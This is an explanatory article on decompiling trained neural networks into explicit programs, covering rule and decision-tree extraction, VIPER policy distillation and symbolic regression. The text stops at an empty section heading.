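# Decompiling trained neural networks into explicit programs

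## What it means to turn a trained network into a program

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Its developers choose the form of the function, collect examples of the behaviour they want, and run a procedure that adjusts the constants until the outputs fit the examples. The finished network may play a game, label photographs or continue a sentence, but nobody has written down the steps it follows. Decompiling the network means trying to recover those steps as an explicit program that behaves as the network does. The program may be a list of if-then rules, a formula, a finite-state machine (a fixed set of states with a table giving the state that follows each input) or ordinary code in a language such as Python.

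The term "decompiling" comes from software engineering. A compiler translates source code into machine code, which people can barely read, and a decompiler works backwards from machine code to something like the source. Unlike nearly all machine code, a trained network never had a source, so there may be no short program for a decompiler to find. Researchers have pursued the idea since the 1990s. They began by turning small networks into rules and decision trees, and by 2026 they were applying it to parts of large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

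### Weights, activations and training

One network is small enough to write on a single line:

f(x) = 0.98·ReLU(x) + 1.03·ReLU(−x)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has two neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a constant, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, here ReLU. These constants are called weights. The weights into the two neurons are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are 0.98 and 1.03. The neurons' outputs for a given input are called activations. At x = 10 they are 10 and 0, and at x = −10 they are 0 and 10. The weights are fixed once training ends, while the activations depend on the input.

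Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and larger networks stack layers so that each one operates on the activations of the layer before. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early layers in an image model may detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Such networks are hard to read because of their size. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained networks to play Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory. Each network has two layers of 64 neurons and scores 18 possible actions. Even a network this small has 13,586 weights, and language models have billions.

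Most leading language models are transformers, a design built around attention. An attention head mixes information between positions in a text. For every token (a word or a piece of one), the head computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It scores the query at each position against the keys at the positions that position can draw on, then rescales the scores to be positive and add up to one. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) writes the result as A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is the length of each key, and softmax is the rescaling. For a text of n tokens, A is an n-by-n table called the attention matrix, and each row gives the proportions in which one position draws on the others.

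Training starts from arbitrary weights. The procedure measures the error on some examples, nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Each setting of the weights defines a function, so training amounts to a search through functions. Linear regression can only return a linear function, but by the universal approximation theorem, a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough neurons. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, points out that the number of neurons needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the theorem explains less than it seems to. Furman puts more weight on the result that a network of moderate size can perform any calculation that a logic circuit of moderate size can.

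We can therefore learn little from the network's form about which procedure the search has found, and the training examples may not settle the question either. Furman describes a small transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network soon got every training pair right but did no better than chance on the rest, as a stored list of answers would. Much later in training, it began to get the other pairs right too, and by then its weights placed the numbers around a circle and added them as angles. Both procedures fitted the training data. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say more generally in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

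### Answers, activations and weights as evidence

An extractor can fit a program to a network using only the inputs it sends and the outputs it gets back. TREPAN, a method that many later ones build on, labels examples with the network's predictions and grows a decision tree from them. When real examples run short, it generates artificial ones, as *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) explains. The advantage of this approach is that it needs no access to the inside of the network, but it only covers the inputs it tries. Querying the one-line network at 1 and −1 returns 0.98 and 1.03. Those outputs fit the formula above, but they fit a function that changes slope at x = 50 equally well.

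Answers to well-chosen inputs can reveal more than that. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces joined at bends, and each bend is where some neuron switches on or off. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses queries at the bends to recover a network's weights to the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

Most research on the insides of networks relies on activations, the intermediate values a network computes. The extractor runs the network on many inputs and looks for patterns in these values. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this with a recurrent network trained to add binary numbers. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a set of activations forward. The researchers plotted about 10,000 of the carried states and found four tight clusters, which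 correspond to two bits, the digit to output and the digit to carry. Labelling single neurons is usually less useful because many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, as Sharkey and colleagues report.

The weights are the most complete evidence, since together with the layout of the network they determine its output for every possible input. They are also the hardest to read, because many different sets of weights define the same function. In the one-line network, for example, doubling a weight into a neuron and halving the weight out of it does not change the output. Still, some networks have been decompiled from weights alone. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the rules of the arcade game Breakout and the weights of a network that plays it, but did not let them run the network. Each model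 wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

That network was an easy subject. One of the same two language models had written its weights directly from a plan, with no training, and had left all but about 4 per cent of the 20,486 at zero. The result behaved like a compiled network, meaning one whose weights come from a known program and not from data. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, had a language model read only the weights of image classifiers trained in the ordinary way, with about 125,000 weights each. The model did accurate arithmetic near the input and the output but showed no sign of tracing the computation in between. It mistook networks trained on fast-food pictures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a familiar collection of animal and vehicle photographs.

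### Explaining, imitating and replacing

The outputs of decompilation vary as much as the inputs. The least demanding output is a written explanation, such as "this head attends to the previous word". Such explanations are easy to produce but hard to test. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that an explanation can be a story people impose on a network rather than an account of what it computes, and notes that the field has no accepted measure for telling the two apart.

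A program that imitates the network is easier to check, because anyone can run both on the same inputs and count the disagreements. TREPAN's trees are programs of this kind. The network stays in use, and the tree serves as a readable model of its behaviour.

A program that replaces a network, or part of one, has to perform the function of what it replaces. Hayes and colleagues test imitation and replacement separately. They first score how closely a short Python function reproduces a head's attention matrix, then substitute the function for the head and measure how the language model's predictions change. A good score on the first test guarantees little about the second, because small errors in one part can greatly affect the parts that depend on it.

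Four terms recur in evaluations of extracted programs. Fidelity is how often the program gives the same output as the network on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is how often an output is right for the task. Program length, measured in lines, tree nodes, terms or bits, is the usual measure of simplicity, and shorter programs tend to have lower fidelity. A causal intervention changes or replaces an internal part of the network to see what the output depends on. For example, setting the first neuron of the one-line network to 0 drops the output at x = 10 from 9.8 to 0 but does not change the output at x = −10, so the neuron matters only for positive inputs.

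A program can have high fidelity to a network and still differ from it in accuracy. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 test cases and an extracted program agrees with it on 95. If the network is right and the program wrong in all five disagreements, the program's accuracy is 85 per cent. If the program is right and the network wrong in all five, the program's accuracy is 95 per cent, but it reproduces only half of the network's ten mistakes and is a poor guide to how the network fails. For this reason *NN2Rules* (2022) reports fidelity on the network's errors separately. Fidelity also depends on what counts as the same output. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) counts a match only if program and network make the same prediction at every scored position in a sequence, and calls a decompilation faithful if the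 match rate is at least 90 per cent.

### Why a circuit is not yet a program

Much of the research on how networks work internally looks for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that suffice for one behaviour. Researchers find circuits by causal intervention. They remove a connection and keep it in the circuit if its removal changes the output. This identifies the parts that matter, but researchers must still work out what those parts compute. The circuit also usually holds for only one template of input at one length.

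Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between a circuit and a program with a network that copies a string in which no symbol repeats. Given "d a c b" and a separator, the network must output "d a c b". Once it has written "a", it has to find the earlier "a" and output the symbol that came next, "c". That pair may be anywhere in the input, so a circuit would connect the output to every position, and a longer string would need a larger circuit. The extracted program needs two main steps, which don't depend on the string's length. It marks each position with the symbol just before it, then finds the position whose mark equals the current symbol and copies the symbol there.

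Turning circuits into a program assumes that there is a program to find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists this among the field's working assumptions. On this view, activations encode variables, layers combine the variables in circuits, and the circuits together carry out an algorithm that people can at least partly describe. Furman defends a strong version, in which training generally finds something like a program built from simple pieces. Furman concedes that clean examples are rare, but compares the search to probing a games console's individual transistors, which would not reveal the game's code even though the code is there.

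Goworek and colleagues are more doubtful. They think a few rules are enough to play Breakout well, but that most tasks people train networks for, such as recognising handwritten digits, have no such program. Huang and colleagues take a position in between. Their method failed on the networks that could not handle inputs longer than those in training, and they think this is because those networks probably contain no short program. They may well be right, though it is hard to tell a missing program from one that the method is too weak to find.

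### What happens when 0.98 and 1.03 become 1

*On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) treats each ReLU neuron as an if-then-else statement that returns the neuron's input if it is at least 0 and returns 0 otherwise. Applying this to both neurons of the one-line network gives a program that returns 0.98x when x is at least 0 and −1.03x otherwise. This program has perfect fidelity, but it is slightly ugly, and most people who saw it would want to replace it with abs(x), the absolute value of x.

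The network outputs 9.8 at x = 10 and 10.3 at x = −10, while the program abs(x) outputs 10 for both. If fidelity requires equal outputs, abs(x) matches the network only at x = 0. If outputs within 3 per cent of the network's count as equal, it matches everywhere. The absolute gap still grows with the size of the input, to 20 at x = 1,000 and 30 at x = −1,000, and even a small gap can change a later decision. For example, if the next step tests whether the output is at least 10, the network's output fails at x = 10 but the program's passes.

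Whether the rewriting has lost information or removed noise depends on what the network was trained to do. If its developers trained it on absolute values, the slopes 0.98 and 1.03 are small errors left by imperfect training, and abs(x) corrects them. If they trained it to predict the cost of missing a delivery time, and arriving early really does cost a little more per minute than arriving late, then the network learned the difference between the slopes from the data, and abs(x) discards it. The weights are identical in both cases, so the evidence has to come from a specification of the task, from the training data, or from training the network again from other starting points to see whether the same slopes return.

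Automated methods need a rule for when to round a weight. Michaud and colleagues describe a network as fuzzy and a program as precise, and their method rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. It would leave 0.98 and 1.03 unchanged, while a tolerance of 0.05 would round both to 1 and produce abs(x). Rounding was a reasonable choice in their experiments because the tasks mostly involved bits and integers, and they kept only tasks on which a network had reached 100 per cent accuracy. There is much less reason to expect whole-number weights in a network trained on prices or photographs.

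### Understanding a network and replacing it

One of the two hopes behind this work is to understand the network. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. The goals they have in mind are spotting signs of dangerous behaviour, editing faulty mechanisms, and learning from networks that outperform every tool people have designed, as in protein structure prediction.

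The other hope is to replace the network with a program that people can check. No finite set of tests covers every input, but it may be possible to prove that a short program is correct. Michaud and colleagues extracted a few lines of Python from their binary-addition network that add digit by digit and carry. They then used Dafny, a verification tool, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. This second hope is the basis for proposals to train frontier systems, the most capable general models of their time, and rewrite them as code before use.

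The two hopes require different extracted programs. A program meant to explain the one-line network should keep 0.98 and 1.03, because they are part of how the network behaves, including its errors. But someone who wants a dependable absolute-value function should use abs(x) and discard the network. A proof about abs(x) is then about the program, and applies to the network only as far as the program is faithful to it.

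## Extracting rules and decision trees from a network's answers

Early extractors worked on small classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a few categories, and returned if-then rules or decision trees. A decision tree is a set of nested tests on the input, with an answer at each leaf. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classified the methods of the time, and researchers still use its terms. A decompositional method derives rules from the network's weights, neuron by neuron. A pedagogical method uses only the network's behaviour, and an eclectic method combines the two, as *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) explains.

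### Reading rules off single units

The best-known decompositional method comes from Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993). They translated rules written by biologists into a network, trained it on examples and translated it back into rules. Their method assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, and that each unit's meaning stays roughly the same during training, so the extracted rules can reuse the biologists' names.

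Suppose a unit has five on-off inputs, a to e, with weights 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and switches on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 6. Earlier methods searched for every set of inputs that is enough to switch the unit on. Here they would return three rules: a and b, a and c, b and c. The list quickly becomes unmanageable, since a unit that needs any 5 of 10 equal inputs would produce 252 rules.

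Towell and Shavlik instead group similar weights and replace each weight with its group's average, which gives 4.0 for a, b and c and 0.2 for d and e. They then delete any group that cannot affect the result. Together d and e add at most 0.4. The total is therefore at most 4.4 with one of a, b and c on, and at least 8 with two on, so d and e never change whether it exceeds the threshold of 6. The method next retrains the thresholds to correct any errors these steps introduced, which this unit does not need. The remaining condition is that 4 times the number of active inputs among a, b and c exceeds 6, or "at least 2 of a, b and c". Rules of this form are called M-of-N rules.

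The rule is exact for this unit, but in a whole network the small weights that the method deletes can add up. Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in DNA analysis: recognising promoters, which are short sequences that start the expression of a gene, and finding the points where cells cut out superfluous DNA. The rules agreed with the networks on 99 per cent of the training examples for the first problem and 93 per cent for the second. On the examples that the networks got wrong, agreement fell to 10 and 31 per cent. The rules were about as accurate as the networks on new examples. For promoters, nine rules replaced a network of about 3,000 connections, and they showed that the network had learned to ignore the biologists' rules about the twist of the DNA helix.

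This worked partly because the networks were first built from rules. In a network trained from arbitrary weights, the units have no names, and a ReLU unit can take any value from 0 upwards.

### TREPAN's queries

TREPAN avoids both difficulties because it works without examining the network's internals. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treat the network as an oracle that returns a category for any input. The algorithm grows its tree from a single leaf, one node at a time.

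TREPAN needs artificial examples because each test divides the data among the branches, so few real examples reach the deeper nodes. To choose the test at a node, it draws random inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path from the root until it has at least 1,000 examples, real and artificial combined. The network labels them all. TREPAN draws each feature separately, according to how often its values occur in the training data. This method is simple but ignores correlations between features, so some artificial examples may combine values that never occur together in practice. The tests can be M-of-N conditions, which TREPAN builds by starting with the best single test and adding conditions as long as they help.

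The order of growth depends on where the tree is losing most fidelity. TREPAN gives each unexpanded node the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that receives 40 per cent of inputs with 95 per cent agreement scores 0.02. A node that receives only 10 per cent with 60 per cent agreement scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first.

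TREPAN leaves a node as a leaf when it is very likely that nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one category. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik required a probability above 95 per cent that the most common category covered at least 95 per cent of those inputs. The user can also cap the size of the tree, which they limited to 15 internal nodes. They compared the results with those of C4.5, a standard program that grows trees directly from the data.

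| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, TREPAN | Internal nodes, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

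Node counts make TREPAN's trees look somewhat smaller than they are, since one M-of-N test can contain several conditions. If every condition is counted, TREPAN's heart-disease trees average 20.8 conditions and C4.5's average 17.5. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees are still much smaller, with 36 conditions against C4.5's 155. TREPAN's trees are 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks, and on the promoter task they disagree with the network about one time in seven.

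### VIPER and the states a student visits

A policy is a function that chooses an action in each state of a game or machine. Reinforcement learning trains a policy network by trial and error, using rewards. Extracting a tree from a policy raises a problem that does not arise with classifiers, because the tree's actions determine which states come next. If the training examples come only from the network's own games, one small mistake can lead the tree to a state that the network never reached, for which it has no example to copy.

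*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this with an algorithm called VIPER. The network first plays some games, and VIPER fits a tree to its moves. In each later round, the latest tree plays instead. VIPER labels each state the tree visits with the action the network would have taken there, adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits a new tree. After a set number of rounds, it returns the best tree. An older method, DAGGER, already used this loop.

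VIPER's addition is to weight each state by how costly a mistake would be. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the teacher afterwards, and V(s) the total from following the teacher throughout. The weight is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

with the minimum taken over the available actions. Suppose that in the game Pong the ball is far away, and the three possible moves are worth 10, 10 and 9.9. The weight is 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the moves may be worth 10, 9 and 9, which gives a weight of 1. VIPER then samples the second state ten times as often as the first when it fits the tree.

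The weighting is used because plain fidelity can be a misleading measure for policies. Bastani and colleagues describe what amounts to a corridor, with a large reward through a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The teacher walks left and enters the door. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher in every state except the one at the door but gets no reward, while a student that always walks right gets nearly the full reward despite disagreeing with the teacher almost everywhere.

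On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that won every point, as the network did. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A tree of 31 nodes played a simplified Pong perfectly, and three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAGGER's, do not offer the best available balance of size and performance.

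Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because it is much easier to prove things about trees than about networks. They tried to prove that the 31-node tree never loses simplified Pong, but found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. After they added one node at the top of the tree, the proof succeeded. The original network did not fail in that position, so the extraction had introduced the fault, and perfect scores in 50 test games had not revealed it. For the cart, they proved that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps under a linear approximation of the physics. For Atari Pong, where they had no model of the game, they proved only that small changes to the input would not change the tree's move at five chosen states.

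### Larger studies in 2025 and 2026

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, ran the student-and-teacher loop on a much larger scale. From publicly available networks, they extracted about 40,000 small policies for simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were trees of 4 to 128 nodes, linear formulas, trees whose tests combine several features, or neural networks much smaller than the originals. To compare them, they rewrote every policy as plain Python without loops, then measured the size of the code and the time it took to choose an action.

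The extracted policies almost always matched their teachers on the simple control tasks, but on average did worse than them on robots and Atari games. No type of program was best on every task. Trees did best on the Atari games, while a small network gave the best balance of score and simplicity for landing a simulated spacecraft. Fairly simple policies could solve Pong, which has 20 input numbers and counts as solved at a score of 14 out of 21. None could solve Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 input numbers. Across all tasks, the number of inputs was the best predictor of how complex a good policy had to be.

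Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed larger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves, in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. On most of their ten tasks, the tree scored about as well as its teacher. It did much worse on the two hardest, scoring 5,023 to the teacher's 8,898 on HalfCheetah and 1,815 to 3,917 on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. VIPER's HalfCheetah tree had kept 96 per cent of its network's score, but that tree was several times larger and its network was much weaker. On one version of the spacecraft task, the tree beat its teacher by 233 to 149, which means that it was not behaving as the network did.

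Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their best method counts how often play passes through each node, removes the least-used nodes, runs the policy again and restores the nodes if the score has dropped too far. A cart-pole tree shrank to six leaves with no loss of performance. On another version of the spacecraft task, a tree went from 1,024 leaves to 32 while its average score fell from 237 to 206. Larger trees, with around 120 leaves, scored only about 140 to 160, but scores varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

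### Pixels, interacting features and trees too large to read

VIPER's Pong network takes images as input, but the extracted tree takes seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, which separate software computes from the image. Kohler and colleagues also gave their Atari policies lists of objects instead of pixels. The brightness of one pixel gives little information about where the ball is, so a tree that tested pixels one by one would need different branches for each place the ball could be. The extracted program therefore replaces the network's choice of action but not its image processing, which for many networks is the harder part.

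Trees also work badly when features matter only in combination. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a constant, so it cannot test directly whether the ball is to the right of the paddle. It has to approximate the answer with many separate tests of the two positions. In an extreme case, a tree that determines whether an odd number of 20 switches are on has to test all 20 on every path, which requires 1,048,576 leaves. A program could count the switches with a loop in a few lines.

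A faithful tree may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for this, arguing that although one can always list the tests that led to an action, nobody can work through a deep tree unaided. A short program can also be unclear. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) extracts both trees and linear formulas for agents that play Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. One formula is a constant plus a weighted sum of eight numbered features, which is easy to calculate but means little to a reader who does not know what the features stand for.

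### Whether to start with the network at all

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should train an interpretable model from the start for decisions about bail or medical treatment. An explanation that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, and one that matches it in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the rest, without anyone knowing which those are. The explanation may also rely on different features from the network. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal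 history.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least on structured data with meaningful features. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, yet three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. But in the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, Rudin says that interpretable models are much harder to train.

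That difficulty supports the best reply to Rudin, which is that learning from a trained network can work better than learning from the raw data. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. Both programs grow trees, but TREPAN could query the network for as many labelled examples as it needed. The case is stronger for policies, because rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, whereas a trained network gives an answer for every state. When Bastani and colleagues trained a tree policy for the cart directly, it scored only 104 points out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs.

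The reply has weaknesses, though. C4.5 dates from the early 1990s, and Rudin objects to comparing old tree programs with new networks. The three rules for rearrest came from a newer algorithm that searches for a provably optimal list. For tables with a few dozen meaningful columns, Rudin is probably right that the network is unnecessary. But training a new model does not help someone who needs to know how a network already in use behaves.

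Language models can also write readable control policies without anyone training a policy network. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models write, test and revise control programs on 27 tasks. The best model's programs averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.656 for networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Writing the programs took 23 hours, while training the networks took about 5. In *Code to Control* (2026), programs written by a language model beat PPO on all six Atari games tested when PPO had trained for 100,000 steps, and on three of the six when it had trained for 20 million. The programs' scores come from the best episode in each run, which is a generous measure. Even so, these results weaken the argument that a readable controller needs a trained network as its teacher.

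## Replacing networks with short mathematical formulas

A decision tree gives one fixed answer at each leaf, so it is a clumsy way to describe a network that outputs a continuous quantity such as a force. A formula may describe the same network in one line. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits given inputs and outputs. In ordinary regression, the researcher picks the form of the formula and the computer adjusts only the constants, but symbolic regression also searches over the form, as Desmond (2025) explains in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*. The data can be measurements or a network's own inputs and outputs. In the second case, the formula is a program extracted from the network. Michaud and colleagues' method and the Discrete Transformer, a network designed for conversion into code, both include a symbolic regression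 step.

### Evolving a formula

Symbolic regression software stores a formula as a tree. The tree for 3x + sin(y) has a plus sign at the root, with a multiplication sign above 3 and x on one branch and a sine above y on the other. The usual measure of a formula's complexity is the number of nodes in its tree, which is six in this example.

Most programs search by a process modelled on evolution. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes how this works in PySR, an open-source program that Cranmer (2023) introduced in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. PySR keeps several populations of formulas. It repeatedly draws a few formulas at random, usually two, and copies one, most often the one with the better combination of accuracy and simplicity. It then alters the copy. A mutation changes, adds or removes a node in the formula's tree, so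 that 3x + sin(y) might become 3x + exp(y), while a crossover swaps branches between two formulas. At intervals PySR also simplifies formulas, turning x + x + x into 3x, and adjusts their constants to fit the data, because a formula of the right form can fit badly if its constants are wrong.

The search returns the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity, a list known as the Pareto front. The user has to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a longer formula.

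### Why long formulas are hard to find

Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) point out in *AI Feynman* that s different symbols can form sⁿ strings of length n. With one variable and 14 operators and constants, there are about 6 × 10¹¹ strings of length 10 and 3 × 10²³ of length 20. With nine variables, the number of strings of length 10 is about seventy times larger. Many of these strings are meaningless or equivalent, but discarding them does not stop the exponential growth. Desmond's program tries every formula up to a chosen complexity, on a scale where a straight line has complexity 5. It takes about 200 hours of processor time to reach complexity 10, and Desmond estimates that even far more computing power would add only about one more node.

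Evolutionary searches can reach longer formulas than exhaustive search, but they can miss short ones. Desmond gave six programs 100,000 noiseless points from the bell curve of the normal distribution, a function of one variable. The exhaustive search found the formula at complexity 7. Only one of the other five programs found it, in a needlessly long version of complexity 11. PySR was among the four that failed.

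### Fitting each part of a network separately

A whole network usually has far too many inputs for a search of this kind. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) instead train a network made of small parts and fit a formula to each part. Suppose the true relationship is z = f(g(x₁) + … + g(x₁₀₀)), and that finding either f or g requires trying a billion formulas. With only the data, f and g must be searched for together, which requires trying 10¹⁸ combinations. A trained network with separate parts for f and g also provides the values that pass between them, so two searches of a billion formulas each are enough.

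They tested the idea on simulated particles that attract or repel one another. One part of the network takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a second part converts the total into that particle's acceleration. This mirrors Newtonian mechanics, in which the sum of the forces on a particle determines its acceleration.

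If a message has 100 numbers, however, the network can spread the force across them in many ways. The researchers either limited messages to two or three numbers, matching the dimensions of the space, or added a training penalty that pushed unneeded numbers towards zero. This should work because the second part must give the right acceleration for any number of particles, so adding messages must be equivalent to adding forces. If messages have only as many numbers as the force has components, each number must be a weighted sum of those components.

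The researchers then recorded the most variable number in the messages for 5,000 examples and ran symbolic regression on it. The table shows part of the resulting list of formulas for particles in two dimensions that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r. Here r is the distance between two particles, Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical parts, and m₂ is the mass of the particle sending the message.

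| Complexity | Best formula found | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.17 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 |

To choose from such a list, Cranmer and colleagues take the formula with the highest value of

ln(previous error ÷ error) ÷ (complexity − previous complexity).

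The formula at complexity 16 is the best choice because it cuts the error by a factor of five for two extra units of complexity, and the next formula reduces the error very little further. It is also the correct law. The horizontal part of a force of strength 1/r is proportional to Δx/r², and the constants 4.59 and −15.5 only mean that the formula's output measures the force along a slanted direction.

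Across eight such systems, symbolic regression recovered the law in all eight when messages had two or three numbers, in six with the simpler penalty, and in four with a more elaborate one. It recovered none when messages were unconstrained, although those networks predicted accelerations about as well as the others. A network can therefore be accurate on a problem with a simple law even if this method can't recover the law from any part of the network.

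### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues next tried a problem whose formula nobody knew. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much more matter than average there is at a halo's location from the properties of the halo and its neighbours. They trained a network on 215,854 halos from a simulation. Only one of the 100 numbers in its messages turned out to carry information. The extracted formula for the excess at halo i is

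δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇),

where M is a halo's mass, dᵢⱼ is the distance to neighbour j, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. Heavy neighbours count for more and distant ones for less. The mean error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

They then removed the densest fifth of the halos and repeated the procedure, which produced a formula of the same form. On the halos used for training, the network's error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the excluded dense halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089. One likely reason is that a ReLU network continues in straight lines beyond its training data, whether or not the true relationship does.

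The formula did better than the network on dense halos because it did not reproduce the network's predictions there. The researchers had also refitted its constants to the simulation data, so only the form of the formula came from the network. This was a single test on one split of the data. Tan and colleagues report a similar result for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Their network was the most accurate on the one trajectory used in training, but the formulas extracted from it had much lower errors over 200 new trajectories.

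### Using a network to simplify the search

AI Feynman, a method by Udrescu and Tegmark, uses a neural network to help find the formula behind a table of data. It trains the network on the table to estimate values at unmeasured points, then uses those values to test for simplifying properties.

One such property is symmetry. If f(x₁, x₂) stays the same when both inputs increase by the same amount, f depends only on their difference, and one variable can replace two. Another is separability. If f is a product g(x₁)h(x₂), then for any constants c₁ and c₂,

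f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂).

When the network's values satisfy this equation closely enough, the algorithm splits the problem and solves for g and h separately.

In Newton's law of gravity, for example, the force depends on nine quantities: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. Matching the physical units on both sides of the equation reduces these to six variables, and two symmetries reduce them to four. The function then separates into one factor that depends only on the ratio of the masses and another that depends on the other three variables. Both factors can be found by fitting polynomials.

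AI Feynman found all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while the best earlier software found 71. Of 20 harder equations, AI Feynman found 18 and the earlier software found 3. These data had no noise, though, and AI Feynman could recover the gravity equation only when the noise was no more than about one part in 100,000.

Later tests have produced weaker results. SRBench is a public benchmark for symbolic regression, which Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) expanded in *Call for Action*. According to *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026), AI Feynman solves 55.8 per cent of SRBench's Feynman problems without noise, 33.1 per cent with noise of 0.1 per cent, and 0.7 per cent with noise of 10 per cent. That paper's new method solves 74.1 per cent without noise but only 0.9 per cent at the lowest noise level. *EditSR* (2026) presents a method that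 stays above 50 per cent at every noise level tested.

Noise matters for decompilation because a network only approximates the function it has learned. Udrescu and Tegmark's networks had errors of 0.001 to 0.1 per cent of the typical output. These errors are smoother than random noise, so the two are only roughly comparable, but a method that needs nearly exact data is unlikely to work well on a network's outputs.

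### Networks made of curves

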